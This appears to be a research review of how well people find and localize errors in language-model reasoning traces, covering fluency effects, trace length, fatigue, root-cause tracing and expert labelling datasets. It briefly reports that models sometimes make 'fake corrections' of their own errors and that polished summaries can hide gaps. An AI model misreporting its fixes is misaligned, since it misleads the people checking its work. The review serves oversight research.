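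If ease of reading causes the illusion, making the text harder to read should weaken it. In Song and Schwarz's first experiment, with 32 students, 88% answered "two" when the question was in a clear font and 53% when it was in a grey script. The same percentages correctly answered an ordinary question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, so the difficult font made people doubt good answers as much as bad ones. A second experiment, with 60 students and a question about Joshua and the whale, found effects in the same direction, but the effect on the ordinary question was not significant.

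Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, could not reproduce the font effect on the Moses question. Their main analysis pooled 17 experiments in which more than 7,000 people attempted three short mathematics problems with tempting wrong answers. People solved an average of 1.43 problems with the clear font and 1.42 with the difficult one. Only the original experiment, with 40 Princeton students, had found a significant benefit. Making a trace hard to read is therefore not a promising way to get people to check it.

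Fluency also doesn't fully explain the effect of confident wording, since adding "definitely" to a sentence doesn't make it easier to read. Readers may instead take the word as the writer's assurance that a point needs no further checking. Fluency fits the results for omissions better, because the researchers deliberately smoothed the text over each gap.

### When the reader can recompute a step

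Unlike someone answering a trivia question, a reader checking mathematics doesn't have to rely on memory or a feeling of familiarity. Someone who multiplies 10 by 6 will get 60, even if a convincingly worded solution gives 50. If readers recomputed every step, fluent wording would have very little effect on whether they caught wrong calculations.

In *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008) asked people to decide quickly whether additions of patterns were correct. People accepted more of the additions when the patterns were symmetrical, whether the sums were right or wrong, so symmetry was not simply helping them calculate. The time pressure limits what this result implies about careful readers, but the undergraduates in the experiment on display formats had no time limit and still missed errors in grade-school arithmetic.

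The data from Meyer and colleagues show a similar gap between what people can work out and what they do. In one of their three problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. In two of the experiments, the researchers later told participants that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. With that hint, 2,145 people solved all three problems. Before the hint, the same people had solved about 2.46 on average, so they had failed about 18% of the problems they were able to solve. They were solving problems rather than checking someone else's solution, but a reader who accepts a plausible line skips the same kind of work.

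Some mathematical errors resemble the Moses illusion, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two" because Moses is similar to Noah. The faulty step in the cosine problem from ProcessBench used cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false but looks like the standard identity sin θ = sin(180° − θ). A reader who half remembers the sine identity may accept the cosine version. Copying a six-inch tile as an eight-inch one similarly replaces the correct value with a wrong one of the same kind. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such near-matches are harder to find than other mathematical errors, so the parallel is only a plausible guess.

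Recomputing gives much less protection against omissions. If a proof divides by *x* without first showing that *x* is not zero, every line of algebra may still look correct. The reader has to work out what the step requires and then search the earlier text for it. In a trace of several thousand tokens, the condition could be stated almost anywhere, even after the step that needs it. Omissions are therefore probably hard to find in long mathematical traces too, although the measured rates come from short moral arguments.

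### Polished proofs and clear ones

Mathematicians also use surface impressions, which are often informative when the author is human. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe a "smell" that experienced readers notice before they check individual steps. People who lack mathematical judgement tend to write proofs with visible oddities, which make readers suspicious early. Surface impressions are less informative for proofs written by language models, because training makes their output resemble correct human proofs whether or not the argument works. Klowden and Tao note that such a proof can look flawless and still contain an elementary mistake, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime. The best current models probably make fewer mistakes that crude, so a larger share of their mistakes would be subtle.

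Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, which compared the style of model-written proofs on 382 competition problems. Models that failed to solve a problem often produced elegant but incorrect proofs. The researchers had to exclude these from the comparison because weaker models would otherwise have earned high marks for style. Automated graders can also give too much credit to a proof that looks finished. Both papers show that misleading texts exist, but neither measured how often polish misled a human reader.

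Clear writing probably helps readers find errors. Petrov and colleagues point out that padding can bury the main idea of a proof and that a simpler argument takes less time to verify. By their measure, proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. The experiment on display formats is better evidence. Readers located more errors with the diagram than with plain text, which suggests that making reasoning easier to read does not always hide mistakes.

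The two sets of findings are compatible, because different things can make prose easy to read. The diagram helped readers check steps by showing where each quantity came from. A booster such as "clearly" adds nothing they can check, and a smooth transition over a missing premise removes a cue that it is missing. Shortening a proof can make errors easier or harder to find. It removes clutter, but Petrov and colleagues note that experts reading a compressed argument supply the omitted steps. A reader who does this can also supply a step the model never had.

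Polished wording is probably more likely to hide errors in summaries and finished proofs than in raw traces. In a raw trace, a "Wait" marks a place where the model changed course. A summary can remove those marks and leave a confident account with gaps in it. No experiment has yet compared how many errors people find in a raw trace and in a polished summary of it.

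## Length, skimming and fatigue

A raw trace keeps the hesitations and corrections that a summary can remove, but these help only readers who reach them. At about 240 words a minute, a typical silent reading speed, a DeepSeek-R1 trace of 3,903 tokens takes about 12 minutes to read once. A trace of 27,000 tokens takes nearly an hour and a half, and checking the steps takes longer. Readers may skip parts of a text that long or tire before the end. A longer trace also has more correct steps that even a reader who finishes it attentively could mistake for errors.

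Most experiments on how people read long model output have measured something other than error finding, such as problem solving, comprehension or perceived effort.

### Solving problems with a trace on the screen

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people solved problems with a model's help. The researchers gave 559 people in the United States ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and required them to consult the model on each one. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw a summary of its reasoning and the answer, and the third saw a full reasoning trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers picked questions on which the models scored five out of ten, so someone who always copied the model would score five.

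| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the model (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

All three groups did better than the model, so people must have rejected some of its wrong answers. The group with full traces beat it by the smallest margin. This is only indirect evidence about error finding, because the researchers did not ask anyone where the model had gone wrong, and a person can reject an answer by solving the question without reading the trace.

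The lower score is also hard to attribute to length, because the full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, while the other two groups used GPT-5. Matching the two models' scores does not ensure that they write alike or make the same kinds of mistakes. Only the full-trace group had to press a button to get the answer, which is another difference between the groups. Fernandes and colleagues regard the comparison between people shown summaries and people shown only answers as the clean one, since both groups used GPT-5. Summaries made people trust the model more and enjoy using it more, but did not improve their scores.

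Some participants clearly did not read everything. Of the 183 people with full traces, 19 described them as a burden, and one wrote that the responses were too long to read thoroughly. A few asked the model for a shorter version. About 35% of the full-trace group said they mostly took their answers from the model, compared with 28% of the summary group. The full-trace group finished the study in 51 minutes on average and the summary group in 59, although the full traces contained more text. Either skimming by the full-trace group or longer waits for GPT-5's responses in the summary group would explain this difference.

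Fernandes and colleagues also examined why people overestimated their scores. When their statistical model included both trust and enjoyment, only enjoyment predicted overestimation. They link this to processing fluency, which people can mistake for their own understanding. But trust and enjoyment were closely correlated (0.65), and trust did predict overestimation when enjoyment was left out of the model. Enjoyment also accounts for only about a fifth of the difference in overestimation between the full-trace and answer-only groups. People's estimates of their own scores were nearly the same in all three groups, so the full-trace group overestimated more mainly because it scored lower.

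People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In every group, average confidence was only 5 to 7 points higher, on a 100-point scale, for correct answers than for incorrect ones. If the same is true of checking a trace, a reader's feeling of having checked it properly is weak evidence that they did.

### Effort and comprehension

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate reasoning text. They split the participants into four groups of 25 and showed each group one kind of text for the same five questions about the timing of events. The texts were raw DeepSeek-R1 traces, summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations written afterwards, and short correct derivations generated by an algorithm.

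Readers gave the raw traces the lowest ratings on every measure of interpretability. For "I understood the reasoning followed by the model", raw traces scored 3.46 out of 5 and the other three kinds scored between 4.27 and 4.56. Readers also rated raw traces the most frustrating and the most mentally demanding, at 4.65 for mental demand compared with 2.31 to 2.92 for the others. The researchers ran significance tests only on the difference between raw traces and the algorithm's derivations, which was significant on all the measures.

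When asked whether the reasoning had "no major gaps or missing reasoning steps", readers rated the summaries 4.54 and the raw traces 3.33. They thought the summaries had fewer gaps, even though a summary of under 100 words necessarily leaves out most of the steps in a long trace. They may have been judging how smoothly the text read, since nobody had the original trace to compare with the summary.

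The ratings seem to conflict with the results of Fernandes and colleagues, whose participants reported about the same workload with a full trace as with an answer alone. The tasks may explain the difference, because people rating a trace have to read it, while people answering a logic question can ignore most of it. An interface can therefore display a very demanding text without users feeling any extra effort.

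*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested comprehension more directly. Eighteen people answered questions about three DeepSeek-R1 traces, one as plain text and the other two in interactive displays that grouped the steps and summarized each group. Typical summaries of the model's strategy scored 1 out of 2 with plain text and 1.5 with either display. When people estimated how much of the trace the model had spent checking its work, the median error was 14.6 percentage points with plain text and 0.3 with the displays. This second comparison is not very informative, because the displays showed the share directly.

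With plain text, 17 of the 18 participants correctly judged whether the final answer was right, but the problems were very easy. In one, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sells in total. People could answer that without reading the trace, and the researchers did not test whether they could find a wrong step in the trace. One participant described "scrolling endlessly" through the plain text, and another admitted giving up on such traces.

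Readers may be sensible to stop early when a problem is easy. In the trace for a reading question about dates, 88% of the steps were checking and refinement. A reader who stopped after the first complete answer would miss little if that answer was right. On a hard problem, the model might switch later in the trace from its first approach to the one that leads to the answer.

### Where readers look

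In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to estimate where people looked while reading chatbot answers. The 59 crowd workers chose topics they wanted to learn about, asked the models 1,336 questions in total, and rated the answers. They read ordinary chat answers rather than reasoning traces, and they were not looking for errors.

On average, people paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over them. With longer answers, they moved more slowly and spent more of their time near the beginning. Some people read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and returned to earlier text, and some barely read the answer.

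The averages probably understate skimming. Chang and colleagues screened out 24 of their 83 workers based on how much of their recorded gaze fell on the answers, how much of the text they had viewed, and their written summaries. That would tend to exclude the people who read least. But someone told that a text may contain a mistake would presumably read more of it than someone browsing a topic for interest.

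If people check traces the way they read these answers, a mistake at step 5 is much more likely to be read carefully than the same mistake at step 100. But readers don't have to start at the top. A mathematics undergraduate, one of 16 people who tried Chen and colleagues' error-inspection tool, began work on a 97-step trace by looking at which types of step the tool flagged most often. After several exploratory checks, she concentrated on the plans, results and final answer. Mathematicians also skim proofs for their overall structure, so selective reading is not always careless.

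### Errors in answers of up to 150 words

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, measured error detection, but with much shorter texts. They asked 24 working professionals to judge 15 model-written answers to questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking. Each answer gave an analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven answers, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong and left the analysis intact. They sorted the answers, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length. The table gives the accuracy estimated by their statistical model, with 95% intervals.

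| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answers that readers rejected | 24.5% (13–42%) | 54.2% (36–71%) | 30.7% (17–49%) |
| Correct answers that readers accepted | 71.5% (53–85%) | 81.1% (72–88%) | 79.5% (54–93%) |

Readers did best with medium-length answers, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that there may be a "sweet spot". But there were only seven flawed answers, each to a different question, so each length group had just a few. One or two easier questions in the medium group could produce the same pattern. The researchers' statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty between questions, but there were too few questions to separate difficulty from length.

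The low detection rates are more striking than the differences between lengths. Readers rejected 24.5% of the short incorrect answers and 28.5% of the short correct ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Even in the medium group they missed nearly half the errors, although each wrong conclusion contradicted an analysis only a few lines above it. Some noticed the mismatch, and one described "a switch at the end". The study did not ask readers to name a faulty step. All the answers were also far shorter than a long trace, so the study cannot show how well readers would find errors at several thousand tokens.

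### Fatigue and rare errors

Psychologists have studied sustained attention since the 1940s, when the British military wanted to know why radar operators missed signals. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank dial. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance. Observers missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and the miss rate rose little after that.

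For a trace with one mistake, this predicts that a reader will be more likely to miss the mistake if it comes late. The effect should matter mainly for traces that take more than half an hour to check. Software teams limit the length of code reviews for the same reason. The comparison is loose, though, because the pointer's jump was over in a moment, while a reader can slow down, take a break and reread a line. Parasuraman (1979), in *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention*, found that people's ability to tell signals from non-signals declined when they had to compare each event with one held in memory and the events came quickly. Checking a trace puts a similar load on memory, but the reader controls how quickly the steps come.

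Rarity can cause misses even without fatigue. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for rare targets became less willing to report one, which increased misses but reduced false alarms, while their ability to see the target changed much less.

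If each step counts as a separate picture, a trace with one wrong step in a hundred resembles the rarest condition. If a whole trace counts as one picture, the relevant rate is the share of traces a person reads that contain a mistake. Either way, someone who has read dozens of sound steps or traces should be slower to object to the next one. About half or more of the solutions in the experiments with planted errors were flawed, so those experiments probably avoided this effect almost entirely.

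Researchers disagree about how much of the rare-target effect remains when people can correct hasty responses. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that the effect nearly disappeared. *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) found that it persisted in harder searches. The reader of a trace can return to an earlier step, but will do so only if something later makes them suspicious.

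Proofreading is closer to checking a trace because both involve reading connected text. If the rates from Baker and Wagner's underlining experiment held for a trace, a reader would have roughly a 70% to 80% chance of noticing a plainly false statement. The paragraphs in the experiment were too short to show whether that chance declines with length.

Proofreaders also read differently depending on which errors they are looking for. In *Task Effects Reveal Cognitive Flexibility Responding to Frequency and Predictability*, Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) tracked the eye movements of people looking for misspellings. Readers paid more attention to how well each word fitted its sentence when the misspellings formed other real words, such as "trial" for "trail", than when they formed non-words. Someone checking a trace for arithmetic slips may therefore be less likely to notice a missing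 condition.

### A simple model of a long trace

A short calculation shows how length can make localization harder even for a reader who never skims or tires. Suppose the reader goes through the steps in order and names the first one that looks wrong. The reader catches a truly wrong step with probability *c* and wrongly flags a sound step with probability *f*. To name a first error at step *k*, the reader must accept all *k* − 1 sound steps before it and then catch the error:

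P(right step named) = (1 − *f*)^(*k* − 1) × *c*

With *c* = 90% and *f* = 1%, the chance is 0.99⁴ × 0.9, or about 86%, at step 5. At step 100 it is 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.9, or about 33%.

| Position of the first error | Right step named | Earlier sound step named | Error reached but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Step 20 | 74% | 17% | 8% |
| Step 50 | 55% | 39% | 6% |
| Step 100 | 33% | 63% | 4% |
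| Step 200 | 12% | 86% | 1% |

Most failures in long traces come from false flags, where a reader marks a correct step as wrong. When the error is at step 100, a reader would name the right step 33% of the time. Never missing a real error would raise that to only 37%, while halving the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.5% would raise it to 55%.

Detection scores alone don't show how often a reader flags sound traces. The same reader would flag 96% of 100-step traces whose only error is in the last step, but would also flag 63% of sound traces of that length. For five-step traces, the rates would be 90% and 5%. Studies of long traces therefore need sound traces of the same length for comparison.

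A false-flag rate of 1% may be optimistic. The six-format experiment by Lim and colleagues found false-alarm rates of 7.7% to 20.8% for solutions of about four steps. If every step is equally likely to be falsely flagged, that is roughly 2% to 6% per step. At 2%, the chance of naming a first error at step 100 would fall to about 12%.

The model doesn't include the second look a careful reader would take before settling on a step. If that look cleared nine out of ten false flags and never cleared a real error, the effective false-flag rate would drop from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of finding an error at step 100 would rise from 33% to about 82%. A second look takes time, though, and a tired reader is probably less likely to take one.

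The model also assumes that a mistake on one step does not change the chance of a mistake on another, and that *c* and *f* are the same for every step and reader. In practice, false flags probably cluster. Someone who misunderstands the notation may object to ten steps in a row, while another reader objects to none. If half of all readers never raised a false flag and the other half did so on 2% of steps, the average would still be 1%, but the chance of success at step 100 would be 51% instead of 33%. Dependence between steps can also lower the chance of success, since a reader who stopped following the argument at step 40 is less likely to recognize an error at step 100.

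Skimming makes readers less likely to find the error. A reader who closely reads a random half of the steps, and flags nothing in the rest, would name the right step 44% of the time when the error is at step 5 and 27% when it is at step 100. The loss is smaller at step 100 because skipping steps also avoids some false flags. But the reading patterns found by Chang and colleagues suggest that people do not skip at random. Someone who reads only the first 50 steps cannot find an error at step 100.

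Fatigue would also lower the figure at step 100 from 33% to 30% if it raised the miss rate by ten percentage points, about the size of Mackworth's decline. If it also made the reader flag 1.5% of sound steps, the figure would fall to 18%.

Greater reluctance to object could help. Suppose a reader is just as good at telling wrong steps from sound ones (the same d′) but flags only 0.2% of sound steps and catches 77% of wrong ones. That reader would find an error at step 5 less often, 76% of the time instead of 86%, but would find one at step 100 much more often, 63% of the time instead of 33%. The reader would also reach the error at step 100 and miss it more often, 19% of the time instead of 4%. The caution that makes people miss rare targets may therefore be a reasonable response to a long text when a false flag does a lot of harm, but it is a bad one when the reader's job is to stop a dangerous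 mistake.

### Measuring length and position separately

No published experiment appears to have measured how people's ability to locate an error changes with the length of the trace and the position of the error. Researchers would have to vary the two separately, because an error at the end of a longer trace also comes later. They could keep an error at step 10 and compare traces of 20, 50 and 100 steps, then move the error within traces of 100 steps. Problems made up of independent cases would suit this, since researchers could reorder the cases without changing the error.

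Such an experiment would need about 130 readings at each position to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a localization rate of 33% from one of 50%, plus readings of sound traces to estimate false flags. Recording which steps people looked at would show whether they missed an error after reading it or never reached it. Asking them to mark every suspicious step, as well as the one they think contains the first error, would give the false-flag rate per step, which matters most to the calculation for long traces.

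## Tracing a mistake back to the step where it began

A reader who notices a contradiction in a trace has detected an error, but the step that caused it may be much earlier and look harmless. The following invented derivation has only five steps. A theatre charges $8 for adults and $5 for children. Two adults came for every five children, and the theatre took in $492. How many people came?

1. Two adults came for every five children, so two-fifths of the audience were adults.
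2. If *N* people came, 2*N*/5 were adults and 3*N*/5 were children.
3. The adults paid 8 × 2*N*/5 = 16*N*/5 dollars, and the children paid 5 × 3*N*/5 = 3*N* dollars.
4. Together they paid 31*N*/5 dollars, so 31*N*/5 = 492.
5. Therefore *N* = 2,460/31, or about 79.4 people.

The division in step 5 gives an audience that includes four-tenths of a person, which is impossible. The mistake is in step 1, which uses the ratio of adults to children (2/5) as the adults' share of the audience, which should be 2/7. Steps 2 to 4 each follow from the step before, and the division in step 5 is right, so these four steps are propagated errors, wrong only because they build on step 1. With the correct share, the total is 41*N*/7 dollars and *N* is 84.

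The contradiction appears only because of the numbers in the problem. If the theatre had taken $1,271, the same mistake would have given 82 adults and 123 children, a total of 205 people instead of the correct 217. Tickets for those 205 people would add up to exactly $1,271, so a reader who checked the answer against the takings would accept it. To catch the mistake, the reader would have to compare 82 and 123 with the original ratio.

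### Where an error shows and where it starts

Working backwards is harder when a step depends on several earlier ones. Lee and colleagues found that steps in their traces had an average of 1.3 to 2.0 links to earlier steps, counting links to plans and restatements as well as to premises. At those rates, going back five links from a contradiction could lead to about 4 to 32 different steps, or fewer where paths meet.

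Remarks such as "Wait, no" in a trace can help narrow the search for the original mistake. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on AIME problems, about 17% of the steps that the model rejected with such remarks were original mistakes, compared with about 2% of the steps it approved. When a different model labelled the traces, the figures were 22% and 4%. The two sets of labels differed on how many of the rejected steps were propagated errors (34% or 16%), but in both, about half or more of the rejected steps were correct. Such a remark is therefore a reason to check a step, but weak evidence that the step is wrong.

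Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built PRO, an automated method that looks separately for where an error shows and where it starts (*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*). An ordinary step verifier reads forward and stops at the first step that does not follow from the question and the steps before it. PRO also checks whether each step supports the next one. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO divides that part of the trace more finely and checks it again. Once it has found where the error shows, it selects up to five possible sources, rewrites each one and tests whether the repair removes the inconsistency.

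Wang and colleagues prove that adding the second check never makes the search stop later. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the check only adds places where the search can stop. But a search that stops earlier may still miss the source of the mistake. In the theatre problem, step 1 supports step 2, so the second check would pass. To find the source, a verifier would have to compare step 1 with the question, or try replacing two-fifths with two-sevenths.

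In one medical example, a trace about a ten-year-old boy with newly diagnosed diabetes makes an unsupported causal claim in step 2, continues plausibly, and then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells" in step 5. Beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a diuretic. GoV, a forward-checking method, picked step 5, while PRO picked step 2.

The overall results are less clear. On an arithmetic task with planted errors, GoV's score fell from 99.4% on the smallest problems to 46.6% on the largest, while PRO's fell from 98.4% to 56.5%. PRO's advantage on the larger problems fits the idea that errors are harder to trace when they can spread further, but larger problems also have more steps to misjudge. On medical traces, PRO identified the first error 8 to 15 percentage points more often than GoV, depending on the model that ran the checks. It also raised 2 to 11 points more false alarms,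 so some of the gain may come from flagging errors more readily. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, PRO's gain in identifying the first error ranged from zero to about 6 points.

The most direct evidence that a mistake can show up later than the step where it began comes from removing PRO's final stage, which compares the possible sources. PRO identified the first error in 68% of the flawed ProcessBench solutions with this stage and 45% without it. However, GoV also reached 68% with the same model, so a separate search for the source is not the only way to find it in short solutions.

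### Dependence in the argument and in the model

To trace an error back, a reader has to judge which earlier steps a later step depends on. In the six-format experiment, people disagreed about which of about four steps mattered most. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested a different kind of dependence in traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. They asked 80 people with university degrees 50 questions each. Each question showed a grade-school problem and the trace up to a target step within the first 20 sentences. Participants chose which of four earlier steps would change the target step if removed. As a hint, they saw the start of what the model wrote in place of the target step.

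To find the right answers, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence, kept the others, and had the model write the target sentence again with randomness turned off. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, the target depended on the deleted sentence.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The best participant scored 48%, and people who spent longer on a question did no better. On 25 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Average accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 figure is below chance, which suggests that people chose some wrong options because those options looked like natural premises.

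This experiment measured causal dependence inside the model, which can differ sharply from logical dependence in the argument. In one trace, the model works out that 16 glasses cost $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this question depended on an earlier calculation of the discounted price. The correct choice, which no one could have worked out by following the mathematics, was the trace's opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight on to state the total.

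In another trace, the target step multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get the number in Charleston. The correct choice was "Seattle has 20 sheep", but most people chose the statement that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The calculation needs both facts, but removing the statement about Charleston probably made no difference because the trace repeats it just before the target step.

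The 29% doesn't show how often people can locate an error, because the models had solved all the problems correctly and participants were not looking for errors. It also doesn't measure how well people follow an argument, since someone could do badly on this test and still see that two adults for every five children does not make adults two-fifths of an audience.

The result matters more for explaining why a model made a mistake. A reader might correctly identify the first false step but be wrong about what led the model to write it. Correcting that step might also leave the model's later steps unchanged. Lee and colleagues compared causal influence with the links in the text and found little correspondence between the two, which supports the same caution.

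### Wrong steps that never reach the answer

Lee and colleagues also followed the logical links forward from each wrong step to the final answer. On average, 79.6% of errors were unused, with each combination of model and task weighted equally. The table lists each combination separately. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The numbers per trace are the error counts divided by the number of questions, which is 30 for AIME and 198 for GPQA.

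| Model and task | Wrong steps per trace | Not used for the final answer | Used, but answer right | Used, and answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 4.1 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 17.2 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 7.2 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 14.8 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME | 2.0 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 7.1 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |

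Across both tasks, 83% of QwQ's wrong steps and 87% of DeepSeek-R1's played no part in the final answer. To find out why, the researchers read a random sample of 30 unused wrong steps from the reasoning models. The models had dropped 40% of them by switching to a different approach and 33% through a local check that corrected the step. Another 10% rested on assumptions that the models later rejected, and 7% were irrelevant facts. In the remaining 10%, the automatic labelling had missed a link, so the steps may have been used. These shares are rough because the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 40% runs from about 25% to 58%.

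The error labels are also imperfect. The researchers checked 153 automatically labelled errors and judged 61% to be clear errors, 19% partly wrong and 20% correct steps.

### Reporting every error or only those that matter

A reader therefore has to decide which errors to report. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a chain of reasoning as correct only if every step is correct. Under that rule, a reader checking one of QwQ's science traces would have to find about 17 wrong steps, although only about three of them feed into the final answer. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) instead labels both where an error spreads and where the model's reflection stops it, which separates corrected errors from those that continue.

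The rule should depend on the purpose of the check. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer can work back from it through the steps that support it, ignoring abandoned attempts. But those attempts may matter as much as completed ones to someone studying how a model goes wrong or looking for signs of misbehaviour.

Reporting only the errors that matter takes less time, but the reader must also judge whether the model really dropped a mistake. *FoE* (2026) divides models' responses to their own errors into true corrections, refusals to correct and fake corrections, and finds that shallow reflection tends to catch superficial errors and miss the underlying ones. In the theatre problem, a model might round 79.4 people to 79, which removes the visible contradiction but leaves the wrong ratio in place. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that when models re-examine a solution after reaching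 an answer, they mostly confirm it.

Local checks work better, but they also need to be verified. When a model explicitly replaced one of its earlier statements, Lee and colleagues' automatic judge rated 64% of the originals and 84% of the replacements correct. The models therefore often replaced correct statements, and about one in six replacements was wrong.

Error localization usually targets the first error in a trace. When the final answer doesn't depend on most of the wrong steps, the first one will often be a mistake that the model later dropped, and the mistake that made the answer wrong comes later. Readers still can't dismiss early errors, because *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) finds that the first reasoning step has a disproportionately large influence on the final answer in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

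### False alarms that spread

Software can do some of the tracing by drawing the links between steps. Chen and colleagues' inspection tool, ReasonDiag, searches the web to check factual claims and uses a formal logic solver to check whether conclusions follow from their premises. It marks a step as wrong if web sources conflict or it finds none, and the solver also rejects steps that rely on unstated assumptions. These rules are meant to catch as many errors as possible, even if that means more false alarms.

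The researchers tested the marking on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. Human labellers had marked every error, including those the model later corrected. On average, ReasonDiag found 80% of the wrong steps in a trace, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Simply asking GPT-5 to judge each sentence found 66% of the wrong steps, and 43% of the steps it flagged were wrong.

Many of the false alarms came in long runs. In one trace, ReasonDiag flagged 18 consecutive steps in one place and 98 in another. The run of 18 began with the true statement that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers (for example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 − 6). The web search had returned a related claim that was not equivalent, and the tool treated it as a refutation. It then flagged later steps because they depended on the supposed error. Only 8% of its flags in that trace were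 correct.

Across all 13 traces, 44% of the false positives were propagated this way. A reader who trusts the links can dismiss a whole run of them by checking the step where it starts, so these false alarms may take less time to check than the same number of unrelated ones. The reader still has to check the other 56% one by one.

In the user interviews, each participant worked through two traces. The mathematics student who inspected a 97-step trace started at the final answer, which the tool had outlined in red because it depended on a flagged step. She followed the red links back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. She also noticed flagged steps that no later step depended on, with expressions of doubt just after them. After reading the text, she concluded that the model had been correcting itself.

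A doctoral student traced an answer about baseball statistics back to a claim the model had hedged with "I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the claim as fact, although the model had found no new evidence for it. Someone who read only those later steps would have seen no sign of doubt.

Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, though this score reflects their opinion, not how many errors they found. They still had to do much of the explaining themselves. They could diagnose a factual error quickly from the evidence the tool displayed, but subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject. One participant said that finding the root cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning", and another could not tell which steps were connected when many lines crossed.

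## What expert labelling of long traces required

Chen and colleagues could measure ReasonDiag's mistakes because human labellers had already marked every error in its 13 test traces. Other research groups have paid experts to mark thousands of solutions in the same way, mostly to train or test automated step verifiers. These experts had relevant degrees and often a correct solution to compare with, yet the projects needed several people per solution and had to settle or discard many disputed cases. The records are good evidence of how much work step-level checking takes, but weaker evidence of how many errors one unaided reader would find, because each project treats its experts' final verdict as the truth.

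### Early collections of short solutions

The best-known early collection is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to competition problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. For training, the researchers dropped labels from any task that a labeller could not complete.

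Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule for ProcessBench. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts gave the same verdict, and discarded about 30% of them. Experts often failed to agree even though the solutions were short, averaging fewer than ten steps.

### Raw traces cut into sections

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies much longer texts. Its dataset, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 reasoning traces from three early reasoning models: QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The traces average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246. About 45% of the problems are in mathematics and 30% in programming, and the rest cover science and general reasoning.

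The researchers split each trace at its blank lines, but this produced too many small pieces for people to judge comfortably, so they used GPT-4 to group neighbouring pieces into sections. Each section covered one subtask, such as analysing the problem or checking a result. An average trace had 16 sections of about 276 tokens. Labellers recorded whether each section contained an error and, if it did, gave the number of the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction. They also judged whether each section helped the model reach the right answer, and found about 27% of the reasoning redundant.

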